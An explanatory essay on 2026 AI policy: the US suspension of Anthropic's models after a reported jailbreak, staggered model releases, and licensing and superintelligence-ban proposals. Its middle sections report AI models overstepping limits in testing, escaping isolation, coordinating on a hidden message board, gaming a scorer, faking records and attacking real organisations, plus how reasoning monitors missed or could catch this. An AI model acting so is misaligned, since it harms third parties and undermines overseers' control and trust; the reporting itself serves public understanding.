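On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had found a way around its safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

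Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Early that evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter forbidding it, under threat of civil and criminal penalties, to let any foreign national anywhere in the world use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and foreigners working in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Similarly, a rule about foreigners in the 1990s left most Americans with Netscape's weaker browser.

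Lutnick wrote that the models posed an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 12). A person familiar with the government's thinking also complained of a "lack of seriousness", saying Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

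The need to harden government computers is the administration's best argument, and it justifies a delay more than a ban. If a model might help spies break into those computers, a few weeks to secure them could help a lot, even if nearly all the model's users are harmless.

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic doubted that any company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release new frontier models.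 It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's later tests supported its account. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and at least eight other models, some much weaker, could do the same, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. She said the researchers had asked the model the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

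### Why defenders and attackers need the same skill

Suppose a hospital's website asks for a patient's name and reserves room for 50 letters, but the code has no line that checks the length. A visitor who enters 5,000 letters may overwrite other parts of the computer's memory and make it run her own instructions. Whoever notices the missing line has learned how to repair the program and how to attack it. The difficult part of both is reading thousands of lines of code and seeing what is absent. Even after finding the flaw, a defender may need to write an exploit, like the researchers caught by the Wassenaar controls.

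Defenders and attackers differ in what they do with a model's answer, which usually happens outside the conversation. A penetration tester can show a contract, but anyone can paste in code from a public website and ask a model to fix it. Answering also helps attackers who have no intention of installing the fix, but refusing turns away the volunteers who maintain the code.

Anthropic responds to this by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5's was already larger than any earlier model's. To get the June order lifted, Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. The dispute therefore continued to inconvenience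 harmless programmers after the order ended. The inconvenience is small each time, because a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found, so the new block may not hinder an attacker much either.

### How each restriction ended

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. It allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use the model again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed off the market. Mythos 5 returned first, although it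 had fewer safeguards, because access now depended on who the user was.

That day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the most capable version of which is Sol. At the government's request, OpenAI gave access only to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this arrangement should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. In OpenAI's tests, Sol had found flaws in two web browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself.

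The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and OpenAI released it publicly on July 9. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the June 2 executive order (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), July 8). The official may be right about the law, but after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly feel free to refuse the request. Later that month, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary framework (S&P Global (2026)).

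Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30.

| Model | Who went without | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 70 organizations that Anthropic wanted to add | April 29 (first report) | June 2, if they were among the 150 admitted |
| Fable 5 | All users | June 12 | July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | All Glasswing partners | June 12 | June 26 for the listed American organizations, later for others |
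| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except a small group of partners | June 26 | July 9 |

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so for 19 days the order affected far more people than encryption or spyware licensing ever had. Most Fable 5 users could switch to another model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the organizations on the June 26 list were all American, so allied defenders waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other partners, including foreign ones, could regain access to it.

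Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organized the letter and said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research" (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

The loss to defenders is hard to estimate. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic said, defenders could do that work without Fable 5. Losing Mythos 5 was probably worse, because Anthropic considers it better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview in about two months. The June 12 order did not cover Mythos Preview, so some partners may have gone back to it. Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that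 stayed open because of the order, or the attacks it prevented.

### Letting vetted defenders in first

Project Glasswing gives defenders a head start. If they find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model, a later public release does less damage. Most of the new organizations run services or write software that many others depend on, and each must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The June group came from more than 15 countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a report that all of them are friendly to the United States. Anthropic is thus treating an organization's reputation as a proxy for its intent, and its security as evidence of one kind of competence.

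This leaves out independent researchers, small security firms and nearly everyone in countries that have poor relations with the United States. A rural hospital probably could not meet the security requirements, though it may be the easiest target for attackers. It still benefits when a Glasswing partner fixes a program it uses, but nobody on the list has a reason to examine software that only small hospitals buy. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

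The White House also had a point about adding partners, since each one adds to the risk that a criminal will use the model. If each partner had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting that happen (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is about 5 percent with 50 partners and about 18 percent with 200. But each extra partner may also find flaws that the others would miss, though the first partners are likely to be the most useful.

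OpenAI describes a related approach called differentiated access. It limits default access to its models' most sensitive abilities but keeps them available for important defensive work. It also reviews flagged accounts across many conversations, because persistent misuse is harder to recognize in a single request. Judging people by their conduct is fairer to a little-known researcher than judging them by their employer. But a new user has little conduct to judge, and a patient attacker can behave well until he needs the model for an attack.

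Either approach stops fewer careful people than the June 12 order did. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 could have been more selective, since it withheld the whole model, including the parts unrelated to hacking. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) observed that it was also unclear what a customer had to do to qualify.

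### Acting without published criteria

Anthropic notified the government several times before it released Fable 5, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. American and British government testers had also helped look for weaknesses in the safeguards. On June 12, by the company's account, officials phoned and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. If the government had published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to require pausing access, Anthropic could have checked Amazon's finding against it and either paused access or shown why it didn't need to.

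Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began to draft such a standard afterwards. They proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use and how easily other people could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models found the same flaws. Officials might weigh the four criteria differently, and companies should not be the only ones setting the standard for their own products. Still, even a rough scale would have let the two sides argue about specific criteria rather than about how serious the jailbreak was overall.

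Without criteria, outsiders also cannot tell whether the order was a false refusal. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risks itself, but that this kind of letter did not need the interagency review given to license applications. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for pulling Fable 5 looks weak, but the claim is Anthropic's own. No one can rule out that the earlier quarrel over military use influenced the decision. The delay of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

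The legal basis was doubtful too, because users of Fable 5 received only the model's answers, not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that recent regulations suggest this kind of access does not count as an export, and notes that the same bureau had classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

Officials did gain speed, acting within a day of Amazon's call. No list of criteria written in May would have anticipated every way around a safeguard, and publishing exact thresholds for cyber abilities might help adversaries, which is presumably why the tests under the executive order are classified. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who decides, what kind of evidence counts and how soon a company gets an answer. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would work roughly like this, with a finding, a time limit and a hearing.

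A voluntary framework has the opposite weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The more cooperative developers will probably be the ones that join, so officials may spend their 30 days examining models that companies were already willing to show them. For a company that declines, officials would have to rely on another letter like the one of June 12.

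## The 2026 AI break-ins and how far developers differ

The complaint that licensing catches careful developers holds only if some developers are careful and officials could recognize them. In the ten-developer example, eight were careful by assumption. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests by the companies. Both companies had published safety policies, and that month a panel of reviewers ranked them the two safest in the industry.

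### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Developers test how well a new model can hack so they know what safeguards it needs. They usually switch off existing safeguards during these tests to measure what the model itself can do. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task. It intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

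The agents got around both restrictions. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research investigated what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were mostly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

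Isolation failed because the agents exploited software flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. Some agents refused to join the attack, but many joined even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task or unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

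OpenAI's staff also had warnings. In late May one team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an alert on June 27 led responders to the message board, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents overloaded and crashed an internal server. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the message board, but the agents soon had a new one after OpenAI restarted the tests.

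Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, after agents had also broken into the company's research systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked to have some credentials canceled and learned that they already had been. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21.

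### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The review began on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The contractor Irregular had built all the tests involved. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were online, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

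Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library for programmers, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organization but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

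Anthropic contacted the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed anything, though the earliest break-in dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

The first search had also missed some test runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It disclosed the fourth break-in on September 9, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

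By then Anthropic had changed its explanation. In July it had described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its targets were real and had interpreted it selectively. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

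Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A licensing office that tested models itself would have to avoid the same mistake.

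| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Isolation, monitoring, response to warnings, the models' conduct | A contractor's test setup, both companies' checks, the models' conduct | The same setup and checks, probably also the model's conduct |
| Who found it | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents | Anthropic | Anthropic, after its first search missed it |
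| Break-in to discovery | About 9 days | Up to 3 months | About 7 months |
| Discovery to public disclosure | 1 day | 6 days | Weeks |

### Careless or ill-intentioned

Neither company was clearly more competent than the other. OpenAI had the harder problem, because its agents used flaws that nobody had known about, but its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks and acted on them too slowly. Anthropic had no such warnings, as far as its accounts show, but its mistake was more basic. Anyone could have found it by trying to open a website from a test machine, and the company skipped that check.

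No published account suggests that anyone at either company wanted these attacks. The models' conduct isn't evidence of bad intent either, because a well-meaning company can train a model that attacks strangers. It is better evidence of how competently the company trained the model. OpenAI's investigators found that during one training run, models had received rewards after getting around their restrictions, which may have taught them to do so more often.

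A company's response to a failure reveals more about its intent than the failure itself. Anthropic looked for break-ins before any victim had complained, and it later published a correction that made its models look worse. OpenAI let outside investigators in and published a long technical report. It also announced its role within a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent for long. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

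That episode suggests that OpenAI was less open than Anthropic, at least in this case, though it may have considered the matter too minor to announce. Comparing the number of failures each company has admitted would be misleading, because a company that had the same lapses but didn't report them would look safer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in an August report on its own risks. For eleven months, the company had not run its filters against help with biological weapons on its contractors' conversations.

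### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which supports licensing, published the latest edition in early July, just before the attack on Hugging Face. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows how many companies failed each area.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
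|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |

Anthropic came first overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Three companies shared the top grade for risk assessment. Even the best companies barely passed on "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

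These grades are a doubtful guide to how safely a company works. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and all three companies that got an F are among them. More than a quarter of the indicators directly measure information sharing. A company could therefore get a bad grade for being secretive despite having excellent security, or a good grade for writing well about its precautions.

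The index also could not account for failures the companies had not yet discovered. When the reviewers ranked Anthropic first, its models had already broken into at least two organizations, in January and April, without the company knowing. The institute could only ask Anthropic questions, while an inspector could have checked the test machines.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

The three Chinese developers in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, all ranked in the bottom half (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). They publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But Alibaba ranked above the American company xAI, and the French company Mistral came last, so a developer's country would be a poor guide to its safety practices even if the grades were accurate.

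Mistral, which also publishes open models, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach. It has a point, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, ban customers, and show reviewers that it does so. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control, but outsiders can then test the model without asking permission. The METR and Redwood researchers, by contrast, could not query the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face at all.

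Developers who release a model's weights lose control over how it is run, and this could still make a difference to safety. After the break-in, OpenAI tested how often its model attacked the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT normally uses. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such protections out. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

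None of this shows whether DeepSeek isolates its tests better or worse than OpenAI did. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, a licensing office could make developers answer that question before licensing them. But an American office would have little power over a developer that trained its models in China, so the companies outsiders know least about might remain the hardest to inspect.

### What an inspector could have seen

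The companies' own accounts describe most of the warning signs in detail. An inspector would have needed access to staff, internal records and test machines to find them.

| Warning sign | When | How an inspector might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover its hacking tests | Before the July tests | By asking what the monitors covered |
| No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 test tasks | Before the July tests | From earlier results |
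| OpenAI's agents left each other messages and reached the internet | From May | By interviewing staff |
| An alert did not stop OpenAI's test | June 27 | From security records |
| OpenAI's agents brought down a server | July 4 | From security records |
| OpenAI's models broke restrictions more often as training went on | During training | Only with better monitoring than OpenAI had then |
| Anthropic's test machines were online | By January | By trying to open a website |
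| Mythos 5 would attack real targets | Before its June release | Probably not at all, since Anthropic's own checks missed it |

The 198 unsolved tasks mattered because agents seldom gave up on tasks they could not finish. These tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, so an inspector could have asked what the agents were supposed to do when they got stuck.

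An official who inspected OpenAI once, before it trained the research model, could have found the gap in monitoring but not the agents' messages, which began on May 12 during a training run. A license required only for public release would not have applied to this model. To catch most of the warning signs at OpenAI, regulators would have needed to visit repeatedly during training and testing, or to require the company to report internal incidents as they happened.

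Inspectors would also need a lot of time. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, for six days in total, and each return visit led them to revise their report substantially. They had records from about 1,300 agents, and many of the records were millions of words long, so they had to let AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7 percent of the records, the agents under investigation had faked some entries as small experiments in tricking the scorer.

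OpenAI chose the dates the investigators examined and had the right to redact their report. The agreed questions did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had responded to the attack. A licensing authority would especially want these answers, and would need legal power to choose its own questions. METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

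Outsiders can see a good deal of an AI company's work if the company lets them. Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access to investigate its four break-ins. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers records from outside the periods when the break-ins happened, and lets employees share confidential information. On November 5, METR also published a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research is progressing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on the company's internal data for that study and learned about several unreleased models.

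Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot from that study, which made METR's work harder for the public to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help others speed up. METR does not accept payment for its work, but the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). It therefore depends on their cooperation in a way that a government inspector with a legal right of entry would not.

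Predicting how a model will behave is harder than checking a company's procedures. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of Mythos 5's test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models attacked only after correctly writing that they were in a simulation, so nobody can be sure what they would do to a real target. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the records of the original Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

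### Whether the gap is wide enough for a license

A skeptic about licensing could conclude that the leading developers are too similar for licensing to distinguish between them. A licensing office that required containment good enough to prevent these break-ins would have had to refuse both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades. One that accepted their standards might have approved nearly every company that could afford a large run and publish a respectable safety policy. Even if officials applied the rules accurately, the license would have worked much like a ban in the first case and much like no rule in the second.

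On this view the complaint about overinclusion is also somewhat weaker, because good intentions and a published policy do not show that a refused run would have done more good than harm. The break-ins do not show that it would have done more harm than good either, since the known damage was limited and companies had switched off safeguards that would have blocked much of this behavior in released products. An expert who thought in June that OpenAI's next run was worth doing could reasonably have raised her estimate of the risk in August and still thought the run was worth doing.

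Supporters of licensing can reply that the companies looked alike because outsiders were comparing documents. An inspector would have found the open connection by trying Anthropic's test machines, and would have learned from OpenAI's security records that a test had continued despite an alert. Both companies have since adopted precautions that an inspector could check. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involve tool use. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also paused some training while it strengthened its security. Anthropic has set new rules for outside testers and moved 150 engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

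An inspector could stage a false alarm to see whether OpenAI's staff actually stop a test within half an hour, then repeat the exercise at every other developer. This would compare companies by what they do, and would be harder to prepare for than a questionnaire. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the supporters' claim that inspection would reveal a large gap between developers is still untested.

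The skeptic's reading better fits the record of OpenAI and Anthropic up to July. They failed in different ways, but it is hard to tell from the public evidence which company an office should have licensed and which it should have refused. The gap between these two and the companies at the bottom of the index may be much larger, but much of the evidence for it is about disclosure.

A license could be useful even if it did not sort good companies from bad ones. If most developers could fix an open connection or extend their monitoring within a few weeks, inspectors could make those repairs a condition of approval. Careful developers would lose some time, while careless ones would have to improve their practices or wait. This would work for faults in a company's procedures but would do less about a model that attacks real targets, because neither company yet knows how to train that behavior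 out reliably.

If the authority refused licenses because of disclosed incidents, it would also give every developer a reason not to look for them, much as a law based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to test for those abilities. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in only because it was gathering documents for an outside investigator. If it had searched less thoroughly, it would have had one fewer incident to disclose. The authority would do better to ask how each company had searched, and to check a sample of the records itself.

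## Proposals to cap or halt training for every developer

If the developers with the best safety grades cannot keep their models from attacking third parties, a government might stop trying to distinguish careful developers from careless ones and limit training for all of them. Under the strictest proposals, no developer, however careful, could train a more capable model for years. Milder proposals would delay every developer by weeks or months.

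### A treaty limit and a federal ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, argues that if anyone built superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task) with present methods, it would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor them.

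The limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, so at the chip prices used earlier, a run at the limit costs about $1.4 million. The ban would therefore cover universities and startups as well as frontier developers. It would have prohibited DeepSeek's R1, whose base model used about three times as much computation as the limit allows.

To enforce the limit, governments would require anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to keep them at a registered site, open to monitoring. At $30,000 per H100, the value used in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), the rule would begin at about $480,000 worth of chips. A single hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so it would be of little use for breaking the limit.

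The draft also bans research into better training methods, because these would let a developer build a more dangerous model within the limit. That could stop a researcher who never trains a large model. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions in fields it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. MIRI's researchers think the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today. They acknowledge that new training methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

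Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national ban in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a way to review models. Landes reports that the pause would apply from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems once the pause ended. A license would thus replace the pause, but the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Penalties include prison terms of up to 20 years and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

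The sponsors define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. They also include AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already match people at a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists different criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. If meeting any one of these criteria were enough, the models behind the 2026 break-ins would qualify. Because a violation could lead to prison, a careful developer would need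 to know which definition applied.

### If nobody can control a superintelligence

Supporters of a universal limit argue that it should cover careful developers too, because if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, a careful developer who built one would lose control of it just as a reckless one would. In that case, good intent would not lower the risk, so stopping the careful developer would not wrongly block a safe project. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

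Equal risk across developers is not enough to support this argument, since they might all be equally safe. As in the ten-developer example, a ban avoids wrongly stopping anyone only if even the safest developer's run would do more harm than good. For real training runs, this requires that the safest developer have a substantial chance of failing, and that failure do far more harm than success would do good. The limit must also be close to the point where runs become dangerous, or it will stop harmless runs too.

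Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputes the claim about the safest developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that AI development does not carry a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

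Amodei gives little evidence that this would remain true of a superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic could build it safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't. Anthropic's newer models did severe harm in far fewer simulated tests than Mythos 5, so a developer's choices do seem to matter for current models. But the people who wrote those tests understood the systems they were attacking, and nobody has tested a model that understands much more than its testers.

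Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". This supports part of the case for a limit, because it is a reason to slow down, but it does not show that every developer would fail even if it took its time.

### What a ban would cost, and whom it would miss

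Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose, as a round figure, that each year of delay led to 10 million deaths that more advanced AI would have prevented. The world has about 8 billion people, so counting only those alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.125 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent could therefore reasonably accept many years of delay. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, even one year is too long, because eliminating the risk entirely would lower it by only 0.1 points.

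The 10 million figure may be too high for MIRI's treaty, since doctors could keep existing AI and the technical body could allow new medical systems. The loss would also be smaller if the ban were temporary. But a delay saves lives only if researchers can use it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the alignment of models that simple was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative, which strengthens the case for stopping now. But under a strict limit, researchers could study only the models they already had and smaller new ones.

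Some developer might discover how to control a superintelligence, and a ban would then cause a false refusal with very large losses. To avoid this, officials would have to recognize the discovery among many mistaken claims. Suppose one claim in 20 is right, and reviewers accept nine in ten of the right claims and one in ten of the wrong ones. About two thirds of the claims they accept would be wrong. If acting on a wrong claim could kill everyone, it may be better to refuse them all. That is a good argument for a ban despite the false refusal, but it is a weaker claim than saying a ban would cause none. MIRI's draft does allow for an eventual end to the limits, which are meant to last only until development can go ahead without these dangers.

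A ban in one country would also not bind developers elsewhere. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped and China did not, Chinese companies might reach the same level within a year. Amodei fears that an authoritarian state would then have the most powerful AI. Supporters of a ban can answer that China gains nothing by building a superintelligence first if nobody can control it, but the ban would still have failed to prevent the disaster. Sanders and Casar would make a worldwide ban an aim of American foreign policy, and Sanders compares it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

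### One permitted project

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Member states would run it as a highly secure, safety-focused project, share the benefits and impose a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere. Other developers could still build narrow models. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss how governments would agree on the moratorium or enforce it.

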